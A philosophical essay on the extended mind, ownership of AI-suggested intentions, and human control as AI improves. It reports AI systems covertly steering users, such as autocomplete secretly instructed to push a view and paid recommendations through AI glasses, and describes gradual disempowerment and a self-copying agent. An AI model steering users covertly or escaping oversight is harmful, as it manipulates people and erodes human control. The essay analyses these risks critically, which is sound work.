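Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily access the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and the entry is there because he endorsed it. They call the fourth feature arguable, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They accept that some cases will have no clear answer.

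| Condition | Otto's notebook | Speech implant's decoder | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available and used | Yes | Mostly, if someone can connect it | Yes, for heavy users |
| Easy to access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically trusted | Yes | Not when the user checks the text | Often, though unwisely |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes | In part | No |

The man with ALS used his speech implant almost every day once his carers could connect it. That is constant enough, since even Otto can't always consult his notebook, such as when he is in the shower. But the man read and rated each sentence, so he treated the decoder's output more like a draft than a memory. The instant voice gave him no time to check its output, but relying on it for that reason is different from trusting it. The sentences he confirmed helped train the decoder, which is a kind of past endorsement,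 but he never endorsed the language model's estimates of which words are likely.

The four conditions don't fit a decoder well because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for stored beliefs, while a decoder carries out a process. The parity principle applies more directly. A healthy brain also turns an intended message into words, and we count that process as part of the speaker's mind. Clark describes a Tetris player with an implant who rotates the shape with a command straight from the motor cortex, and he thinks the implant would count as part of the player's mind. The case for counting a speech decoder as part of the user's mind is therefore fairly good.

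Even if the decoder is part of the user's mind, not every word it produces is what the user meant to say. Someone who says "beach" when she means "bleach" hasn't said what she meant, even though the slip came from her own mind. The decoder's substitutions would be slips of the same kind, and we would still want to know how often they happen and who chose the settings that produce them.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many users of AI assistants now fit that description. Clark writes that Otto won't say he doesn't know something until he has checked his notebook. People with access to AI advice were similarly reluctant to answer "I don't know".

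Clark thought that Google searches on a phone would not meet the condition of automatic trust. Chatbots often do, since people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot usually followed its answers even when they were wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not trust a language model in this way, and that a well-used one is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this means that a chatbot counts as part of a careless user's mind but not of the mind of a user who checks every answer. Clark and Chalmers could accept this, since a bad memory is still part of the person who has it, and their thesis is about where the mind is, not how well it works.

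The condition of past endorsement is a more serious problem for the assistant. Otto wrote the address down himself, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time. Dropping the condition would not help much. The contents of Otto's notebook are fixed before he opens it, but a chatbot may give different answers to two wordings of the same question, which makes it hard to say what the user believed before asking.

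An assistant that draws on stored documents comes closer to counting as part of the user's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Clark, Smart and Clowes see a convergence between the extended mind and language models designed to retrieve external information. If the documents are the user's own notes, they could meet all four conditions, but the model's selection and summary of them would still fail the fourth.

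### Connected to a mind or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa think Clark confuses being connected to a thinking system with being part of one. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and suggest that Clark would have to answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. According to Adams and Aizawa, whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process it carries out. Thinking, in their view, involves representations that, unlike the words in a notebook, don't get their meaning from social convention, and it works by causal principles that psychologists find in brains and not in tools.

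In his reply in the same volume, Clark points out that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. He and Chalmers never claimed that the notebook thinks. They also hadn't inferred that it is part of a mind merely from its connection to one, because their conditions were meant to separate the connections that make something part of a mind from those that don't. Clark doubts, too, that something can't be part of a mind if its meaning depends on convention. People can reason by picturing a Venn diagram, in which overlapping circles stand for shared members by convention. Adams and Aizawa respond that a mental picture of the diagram may get its meaning differently from the diagram on paper.

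Progress in AI has removed some of the evidence Adams and Aizawa gave for their view. They argued that brains process information differently from electronic devices, because brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while personal computers, cameras and DVD players can't. Computers now do all three. Adams and Aizawa always presented their view as an empirical one that evidence could overturn. They could still argue that computers do these things by other principles, but they would have to show it from how the machines work rather than from what the machines can't do.

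In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher reject the accusation of a fallacy but add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it produces. By this standard, the users who disowned messages Claude drafted for them had not formed one mind with it, at least for those messages. Taking responsibility is close to endorsement, which some philosophers think makes an intention one's own.

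### A part that proposes the goal

Otto decided to see the exhibition, and the notebook supplied only the address. The philosopher Keith Butler objected that the brain always makes the final decision, so the notebook can't be part of the real cognitive system. Clark replied that, by the same rule, if the frontal lobes made the final decision, only they would count as the mind, and a person's memories would no longer be part of her.

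This is a good defence of the notebook, because long-term memory doesn't make decisions either. An AI assistant raises the opposite difficulty, since it may propose the goal as well as the means. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider it crucial that an extender lacks autonomy. In their example, a person who has a program translate a whole text by itself is outsourcing the work. If the person instead uses the same program interactively, giving it some passages and correcting its mistakes, the program extends the person, and together they can produce a better translation than either could alone.

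On this account, the AI is part of the user's mind only if the user directs the task. We would have to know who is in control before we could say whether the AI is part of the user's mind, so the thesis can't eliminate the question of control.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that generative AI fits neither the notebook nor the independent partner. They describe someone at a conference who is searching for a word for Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. When an AI contributes to a text in this way, and the writer keeps some sense of having authored it, they call the process "midtended", between intended and extended. Midtended writing involves small contributions, as when a program completes a sentence while the writer is still forming it, whereas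 exchanging whole paragraphs with a chatbot is closer to conversation. Earlier theorists often described a potter whose idea takes shape as the clay responds to her hands. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating her movements.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's definition relies on the writer's sense of authorship, and people can have that sense even when they contributed little. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that someone can feel like the author of a work that isn't authentically hers. They mention trust, laziness and the fear of writing worse than the machine among the reasons people adopt its words.

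A defender of the extended mind could answer that parts of the brain also produce goals. Hunger makes us want lunch, and we don't think of it as something outside us. Clark and Chalmers even suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also give a restaurant example, a less comfortable one. A diner wearing AI glasses hesitates over the wine list, and a voice in her ear recommends a white wine that suits the fish, the weather and her tastes. The wine's seller has paid for the recommendation. She might have picked that wine herself if she had noticed it, but she might also have picked either of two others on the list. Usually, a tool becomes more a person's own as she fits it more closely to herself. Here the glasses company does the fitting, and she can't tell what other purposes it has fitted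 the glasses to serve.

Clark and Chalmers write that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but that the mere possibility doesn't mean she lacks beliefs. A commercial assistant's maker, however, updates it regularly, so changes by other people are part of its normal operation.

### Extended or hijacked

Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, objects that notebooks lie in a shared space where other people may want to deceive us, so we have learned to check what we perceive in ways that we don't check our memories. Clark replies that people often don't check what they perceive. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene because they rely on the world to stay as it was. Clark thinks that whether a source works like perception or like memory depends partly on how much a person guards against deception. On his view, if Otto noticed someone altering his entries and became cautious,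 the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

This has the awkward consequence that forged entries in Otto's notebook become part of his mind if he never suspects them, but the whole notebook stops counting if he notices a forgery. Clark and Chalmers raised the question of a tampered notebook but did not offer a general answer. Requiring that Otto endorsed each entry in the past would exclude the forged ones, which is a good reason to keep that condition. But it would also exclude most of what a chatbot produces.

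*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies the idea to "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots. It treats these delusions as distributed across the person and the machine. It cites Richard Heersmink's list of features that bind a person to a tool, including trust, ease of access, personalisation and how long the connection lasts. A chatbot that a deluded person consults all day and never doubts would score highly on all four.

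According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in a 2025 paper that generative AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", or critical habits about what they let into it. According to New Scientist, he also worries that minds extended into online services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable.

Critical habits are compatible with automatic trust if users check the source from time to time instead of checking every answer, as Otto might go through his notebook with a friend once a month. Otto and his friend would probably catch a forged address. The diner would find it harder to catch the paid recommendation, because the wine was good.

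### Inside the enlarged person

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI system which is always present can go from modelling a user's thinking to being part of it. It sets three criteria: the user and the AI adapt to each other, the AI performs the same function as the user's own thinking, and the two are causally coupled. Anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, or name something testable that such a system lacks. The paper makes five predictions and says its account fails if long-term studies don't support them.

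But the three criteria don't cover who can change the assistant. Two assistants could meet all three even if only the user can change the first, while a company that sells recommendations can change the second. The second could still have everything required to be part of the user's mind.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) does not settle where the mind ends. It argues that even if an AI is only scaffolding for someone's thinking, those who disrupt it owe a justification in proportion to what they cut off. This seems right, and it means we can say Leggett lost something important without deciding where her mind ended.

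A process being inside the person also doesn't determine who controls it. One woman with a brain stimulator felt sexual desire that seemed alien to her. The desire arose in her own brain, which is inside any boundary these philosophers have proposed, but her therapist could remove it by changing the stimulator's settings.

The same questions apply to the diner if we count the glasses as part of her. The enlarged diner chose the wine, but the glasses proposed it, and they might have proposed a different one if another seller had paid. The rest of her could have refused. The company that decides which wines the glasses may recommend is still outside her. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right about the glasses, the company has changed part of her mind without having to persuade her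 of anything.

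## Whether endorsing an AI's suggestion makes the intention one's own

The diner could think the recommendation over and decide that she really wants the white wine. This is reflective endorsement, which means thinking about a desire or intention one already has and approving of it. Many philosophers think endorsement makes a desire a person's own, wherever it came from. Others reply that whatever produced the desire may also have produced the approval.

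Three invented cases show how their accounts differ. A writer with no firm view on the death penalty uses an autocomplete program secretly instructed to argue against it. She comes to oppose the death penalty, and a month later she still does and intends to sign a petition. A patient with a brain stimulator wants to leave her job and travel. She welcomes this desire while the stimulator is on but considers it reckless whenever the stimulator is off. A man who has lost his job asks an assistant what to do next. It suggests retraining as an electrician and gives its reasons, including his remark that he misses working with his hands. He reads them, checks its claim about local demand for electricians and enrols. If asked at the right moment, each would say that this is what they want to do.

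### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The best-known account of endorsement is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires, which he calls second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. By forming one, a person makes the desire more truly their own.

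Frankfurt describes three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own.

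Endorsement of this kind needs little deliberation. Some people are kind, and want to be, without thinking about it. However, a person who accepts a suggested sentence with one keypress may have no attitude towards the intention it expresses, which would make them like the wanton addict, at least for that message.

In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible for what the addict does, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on one light. By this reasoning, a user's endorsement of an intention would not excuse a company that had designed its assistant to produce it.

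*The Intercepted Self* (2025) applies Frankfurt's ideas to generative AI and suggests that future assistants may work from action plans projected from users' past behaviour. But past behaviour shows only which desires moved people, not which desires they wanted to be moved by. The willing and unwilling addicts would have the same purchase history, so an assistant that planned from it would help both buy the drug.

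### Why the source might not matter

If an intention had to begin with the person who holds it, hardly anyone would have any of their own. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that a person's values always have causes in their past. A woman may have become a vet because a neighbour once let her help with a sick horse. The ambition still seems to be hers, because she thought about it, found out what the work involved and kept at it through years of study.

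*AI as IA* (2025) argues that the same considerations apply to human and AI advisers. A user can override the advice, or follow it only after weighing the justification. People also face many decisions they don't particularly value making themselves. For example, a man who lets an assistant choose his electricity tariff has probably given up nothing he cares about.

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* goes further, arguing that how a person acquired their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible for acting on them. Frankfurt held a similar view, writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility*, 2025). But he added that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's attitudes.

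Responsibility may be easier to establish than ownership, though. De Marco and Cyr (2024) report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that the philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks a manipulated person can be responsible for an action without being autonomous. The writer might have to answer for her signature even if the opinion behind it isn't fully her own.

### What gives the endorsement its authority

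In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are just more desires. When a person's desires conflict, a desire about them adds another competitor, and Frankfurt hasn't explained why the new one should represent the person. A third-order desire could support it, but the same question would arise about that one. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a decisive commitment ends it, because someone who has made one has no further question to ask. Watson considered this answer arbitrary.

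Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. This helps little with AI assistants, because most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the biased suggestions were balanced and so had little reason to feel restless.

Watson holds that people act freely when they act on their values, roughly the principles and aims they would defend in a cool moment without deceiving themselves. He also thinks people usually start by asking which action is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires should move them. They often come to value options they had never wanted before. Watson's account fits the man with the electrician's course better than Frankfurt's does. The man had no desire to become an electrician until he read the proposal, and then he judged the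 course rather than his feelings about it.

Michael Bratman accepts Watson's objection and looks for an attitude that better represents the person. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency* describes his answer as a policy about how much weight to give different considerations. A woman might have a policy of giving no weight to revenge when she decides how to treat colleagues. Such policies connect what she decided last year with what she does now and plans for later. Bratman thinks that because these policies help to make her the same person over time, she controls her desires when the policies control them.

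In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman adds that a person can govern herself at each moment without doing so over time. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and then, with no new reason, decides to leave, each choice may express something he values, but switching reduces his control over his life as a whole. Bratman also distinguishes self-governance from self-management. Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the sirens, managed himself but did not govern himself while they sang. A patient who tells her doctor in advance to reverse certain changes, even if she objects at the time, is in the same position.

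### Cases of manipulated endorsement

Philosophers who doubt that endorsing an intention makes it one's own usually argue from cases in which someone manipulates the endorsement. In a case by Derk Pereboom, which De Marco and Cyr quote, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum begins to think about his situation. The button makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill a man called White, a decision he would not otherwise have made. Plum's decision fits his higher-order attitudes, and his reasoning responds to reasons, yet most people hesitate to hold him responsible.

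Mele compares two killers. Chuck once enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings, and succeeded. Sally was among the kindest people on Earth until, one night, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, because she still has her memories, but when she examines it she finds it fits her values perfectly. She endorses it and acts on it. Chuck and Sally now have much the same motives and attitudes, so anyone who considers only their present state must treat them alike. Many people think Chuck is responsible for the killing he commits but Sally is not responsible for hers.

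The reaction doesn't depend on the new values being bad. If the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values and he spends the next day on charitable work, many people will say he deserves no credit. The reaction also doesn't depend on anyone changing the person's values deliberately. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was once as kind as Sally had been, but whom an electromagnetic storm over her house changes in the same way. A stimulator that altered a patient's values as a side effect would resemble the storm, as would an assistant whose slant came from its training data without anyone choosing it.

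Gerald Dworkin had tried to exclude such cases by requiring what he called procedural independence. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), which applies the requirement to machine-learning decision systems, describes it as a requirement on how people come to identify a desire as their own. In the epilogue to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin contrasts hypnosis and deception, which interfere with a person's reflection, with true information and rational inquiry, which do not. When a person is hypnotized or deceived, we think of someone else as responsible for that person's reasoning and conclusions. He acknowledges that the criteria for telling the two groups apart still need work.

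Biased autocomplete partly fits both groups. Every argument the writer saw may have been true, so she received information and thought about it. But an instruction she didn't know about determined which arguments she saw. By Dworkin's standard, whoever wrote that instruction is at least partly responsible for her conclusion.

Endorsement can also adapt to circumstances without any interference in a person's reasoning. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses such adaptive preferences, and takes its title from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Suppose an assistant's user can book a train with one word, while booking a bus takes twenty minutes of typing. After a year he may sincerely prefer trains. Asking whether he endorses that preference won't reveal whether it came from the ease of booking, but making buses equally easy to book might. A person who deliberately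 learns to enjoy what she can afford has changed her own preferences for a reason, so adaptation isn't always a loss of control.

### Adding the history

On Christman's account, a desire is roughly a person's own if they would accept the way they came to have it. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, this lack of resistance must not be explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

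Mele proposes a more limited condition under which an action is not free. The person's values had for years ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and the person was responsible for having those values. Recent manipulation, without the person's consent, then suddenly and radically changed those values. As a result, the person either could not do otherwise or could do so only because of values that the manipulation also supplied. Sally is not responsible for the killing because she meets all these conditions. Most people who use an AI assistant meet none of them.

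Ordinary upbringing is a harder test for the historical reply. A girl who grows up among musicians may never consider how she came to love music. If she did, she would judge the process by standards her parents also gave her. Christman can still count the love as hers, provided that her upbringing left her able to question it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the opposite case, in which an education takes away a person's ability to question their attitudes, so that their "programmers" in effect govern them.

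Advice can shape standards too. A violin teacher trains a pupil to hear bad intonation, and the pupil then judges everyone's playing, including the teacher's, by what he learned from her. We still consider his taste his own, because he knew what she was trying to do, could argue with her, and had heard other violinists.

Pereboom uses upbringing to argue that no such line is defensible. After the case with the button, he describes a Plum whom the scientists programmed from the start, then one raised in an egoistic society, and finally one in an ordinary world where earlier events determine everything he does. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any neighbouring pair, so if the first Plum isn't responsible, neither is the last. Michael McKenna runs the argument in reverse. He thinks an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and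 should therefore end up undecided about the manipulated one. The argument alone doesn't settle whether to start with the manipulated Plum or the ordinary one.

It is also very hard to say which influences on reasoning undermine self-government without relying on the idea of self-government itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many philosophers say that the influences that undermine it bypass a person's capacities to assess and sustain their values. But *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences may do this too, and that people who hold this view needn't say bypassing always removes responsibility.

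A historical account works best for adults, whose new values can be compared with their earlier ones. A child who grew up with a biased assistant would have no long-standing values for it to reverse, so Mele's condition would never apply. Christman's condition would apply only if the assistant had weakened the child's ability to reflect, or if the child would object to the process after learning about it.

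### The writer, the patient and the electrician

| Account | Writer's petition | Patient's wish to travel | Man's plan to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: the person wants the desire to move them | Hers | Hers while the stimulator is on | His |
| Dworkin: nothing interfered with the reflection | Doubtful | Depends on how the current affects her reasoning | His, if the reasons are honest |
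| Bratman: it fits policies that organise the person's life over time | Hers, if it fits | Probably not hers | His, if it fits |
| Christman: the person would accept how it developed | Depends on her reaction to the hidden instruction | Depends on which state is fit to judge | His |
| Mele: no sudden reversal of values without consent | Not ruled out | Ruled out only if the change was radical and she didn't consent to it | Not ruled out |

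The writer might object to the hidden instruction and still think the arguments were good. Under Christman's conditions, the opinion would then not be hers, because she would have resisted the process. It would be hers under a looser version, which requires only that she would keep the opinion after learning its source. The looser version seems better here if she then reads the arguments on the other side and still opposes the death penalty, because her opinion now has a basis that doesn't depend on the biased program it came from.

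Another of Mele's cases suggests that a person with an implanted belief can still be responsible for some of what they do. Phil is a generous man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgery reverses this belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and for the first time thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers would deny that Phil is responsible for the good deed. But Phil would have helped anyway, whereas the writer might never have considered signing the petition without the program.

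The patient's case depends on which of her two states should judge the other. The Dutch doctors chose the unstimulated state when they asked their manic patient to decide with his device off, which was reasonable because mania had impaired his judgement. But in severe OCD or depression, the illness may inhibit reflection more than the current does, so the stimulated state may be the clearer one. According to Mele, Christman wants his rationality requirement to cover the person's present state as well as the past. That would rule out a manic judge, but it doesn't settle which of two lucid states should judge. On Bratman's account we don't have to choose, because a wish that comes and goes with the current can't organise her life. However, the wish would then not count as hers even if she were right about it only when stimulated.

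The man has the best claim to his intention because he knew where the plan came from and tested it against a preference he had stated himself. But his reasons may have been good without being complete. If a training company had paid for the recommendation, or if the assistant had left out a cheaper course, he would have been steered however well he weighed the reasons he saw. Counting the assistant as part of his mind would not remove this problem.

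### Conditions that researchers could check

Sharma and colleagues turned ideas of this kind into rules for classifying conversations with Claude. Under their rules, a user who weighs the AI's input against their own judgement and makes a deliberate choice has acted autonomously, even if the outcome is poor. When a user simply follows a suggestion and it is unclear whether their autonomy was compromised, the rules require the answer "unknown". This caution is sensible, but even a user who chooses deliberately may rely on judgement that earlier suggestions have already shaped. Four further conditions could help, and researchers can test each by experiment.

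The first test is whether the person keeps the intention after learning its source. Failing this test is strong evidence against ownership, but passing it is weaker evidence in favour because, as Christman notes, conditioning can be strong enough to control what a person identifies with even after they learn about it. In the autocomplete experiments, the shift in opinion persisted despite both warnings and debriefing, but participants may not have applied the information to themselves. A stronger test would be to show each writer the arguments the program would have suggested if it had been instructed to favour the opposite view, and then ask for her opinion again.

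The second condition is that the person has real alternatives. In the social media experiment, people could ask for another suggestion, but it had the same slant. A better test would randomly vary which of several good plans an assistant proposes first. If men in the electrician's position mostly enrol in whichever course is proposed first, the order of the proposals largely determines which course they choose, even though each may have excellent reasons for his choice.

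The third test is whether the change lasts after the AI is gone. The autocomplete experiments did not test this, but other work suggests that some changes do last. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) cites research by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still present two months later. The participants had argued their case and received evidence in reply, which is close to the Socratic inquiry that the paper considers the one general model of changing a view while preserving autonomy. Stability shows that an opinion no longer needs the AI's support, but it doesn't show that the opinion is the person's own, since Sally's new values would be stable too. The test has a different flaw for stimulation, because switching off the device brings the illness back, so a wish that disappears may have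 depended on being well.

The last consideration is the power to revise. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. The paper examines whether users can revise an earlier direction to an assistant and keep authority over what the assistant does. Christman would not require people to be able to revise everything about themselves. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his later work holds that some commitments define a person so completely that demanding the ability to reject them is unrealistic. A mother's love for her child can be her own even if she is unable to stop loving the child. A plan that an assistant proposed last week does not define a person in this way, so the man should be able to drop the electrician's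 course without having to argue with a program that still treats it as his goal.

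## Arguments about where control goes as AI improves

When an AI assistant is often wrong, its user has good reason to question its plans. As its advice improves, she will have less reason to question it, and competitors who follow their assistants' advice without checking it may overtake her. Some technologists conclude that people should link themselves more closely to AI to stay involved in what it does. Critics expect such a link to leave people with a formal role but little influence.

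### The case for a closer link

Elon Musk has argued since at least 2017 that people will have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the main obstacle is the speed of the connection, especially from the brain to the computer. In 2019, when his company Neuralink presented its first implant, he said the long-term aim was a symbiosis with AI. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that for an AI exchanging terabits per second, dealing with a person would be like talking to a tree. He also suggested that the thinking part of the brain already spends much of its effort satisfying older, more emotional parts, and that AI could become a further layer serving the same wants. In this picture, humans would be the source of will and would direct the machine, however much of the work it did.

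Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that humans had already begun merging with machines, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. By that definition, people can merge with machines and lose control in the process. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* is more hopeful about Altman's idea and argues that humans will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

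Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Its first line of research, described in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, uses ultrasound to detect neural activity across much of the brain, with added proteins to strengthen the signal. Most of this technology is not yet usable. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says such a device matters as much as human-level AI because it would make AI meaningful to people.

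OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to express intent. OpenAI also expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. These aims are in tension. A clearer signal leaves the AI less to guess, but a product with a poor signal can still work well if its AI guesses well, as language models do in speech implants. A buyer could not tell from the product's speed or accuracy whether the signal or the guessing had improved. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Someone who has to accept an implant to keep a job cannot realistically refuse the link itself.

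Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears autonomous AI. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if superintelligence is going to run the world, he would rather it were human superintelligence. In his view, even a safe and benevolent AI running the world would leave people as pets with no say in the future. He wants researchers to explore perhaps ten routes at once. In February 2026, a developer described an AI agent that could earn money, improve and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs.

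Buterin's recent proposals need no implant. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) compares good AI to a bicycle for the mind rather than a car whose passenger goes to sleep. He suggests software that lets people ask for changes while the AI is still working, and limits on what an agent may do without confirmation from a person or an independent model.

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus (a pseudonym), proposed a similar way of working for AI safety researchers. A person would steer a language model closely for their own purposes, to avoid turning the model into an agent that pursues goals. They could use a program such as Loom, which shows the model's varied continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, edits it, or goes back and tries another.

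### Ten bits per second

Musk assumes that a faster connection would let people contribute more. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), which surveys how much information people produce in many kinds of task. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, but produces only about 10 bits per second because each letter of English is easy to guess from the letters before it and so carries only about one bit. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the measure counts only differences that change the outcome, such as which key the typist presses, but not the angle at which they press it.

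Zheng and Meister find similar information rates across very different tasks, although the senses take in around a billion bits per second. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the brain and that an implant with far more electrodes might convey language no faster than a phone call. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested and gives other estimates, such as 35 bits per second for speech, but these are also in the tens. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises the stronger objection that every existing estimate comes from people acting through a natural body. Nobody has measured what a person could do after years with a very different interface.

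A slow person could still direct a fast machine, because stating a goal takes few bits. The lower the probability the machine assigns to the goal, the more bits it takes. If an assistant assigns a probability of one half to the dinner its user wants, she needs one bit to confirm it. If it assigns a probability of one in a million, she needs about 20 bits, which takes two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. So people can state even unusual wishes quickly, as long as the interface lets them say more than yes or no.

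In Loom, a person steers a text by choosing among continuations written by a language model. Choosing one of eight supplies 3 bits of information. If each continuation is 50 words long, it contains roughly 300 bits, so the person contributes about 1% of the information. Yet over a hundred such choices, the person decides among 8^100 possible texts. However, the person can only choose from the branches the model offers.

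Checking an AI's work takes a person far longer than asking for it. At about six bits per word, a 10,000-word report contains about 60,000 bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts reading speed at 28 to 45 bits per second, above which comprehension suffers, so the report takes between 22 and 36 minutes to read. An AI can write it in a minute or two. A faster link out of the brain, which Musk emphasises, would not speed up the reading. If a decision takes ten seconds of reading and thinking and one second of typing, an implant that removed the typing would save only one of those eleven seconds.

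### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power. People now steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems need them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers can't neglect them for long, whereas states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the taxes, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to treat their citizens more as oil states do.

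People could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Suppose that job applicants have AI write their applications and employers have AI read them. Each applicant and employer directs their own assistant, but soon nobody can get a job without one, and what counts as a good application depends on how employers' AI rates text written by applicants' AI. No user chose this, and a closer link between each user and their assistant would not prevent it.

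Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that supervision will help, because they expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Politicians might keep the power to decide but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials who tried to review the AI's reasoning might need more AI to understand it.

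The argument has many steps, and there is no close historical precedent for testing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. Building AI takes factories, power stations, investors and political stability. If humans' loss of influence damaged these, it might slow the AI progress that was causing it, though the damage would also harm people.

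Supporters of merging reply to Kulveit and colleagues that firms and states would still need people if people linked to AI did better work than AI alone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, doubts that adding a person would improve the work. He compares the combination to an aeroplane built around a living bird, which would cross the Atlantic more slowly than an ordinary aeroplane. He also expects dangerous AI to arrive well before brain interfaces are good enough to matter.

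Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify. Humans evolved to handle complicated social situations, and AI companies train their models on what humans have written, so in a sense they are already building the aeroplane around a bird. This explains why AI needed people to learn from, but not why it would need a person to help it make decisions. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human. He had already said that in a competitive world, the side that hands its decisions entirely to the machines will win. He offered that as a reason to merge, but it is equally a reason to expect merged humans to lose.

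Chess partly supports both men. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to consult and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add little. But chess has an agreed definition of winning, which the programs never had to work out.

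### What accuracy does to the human's share

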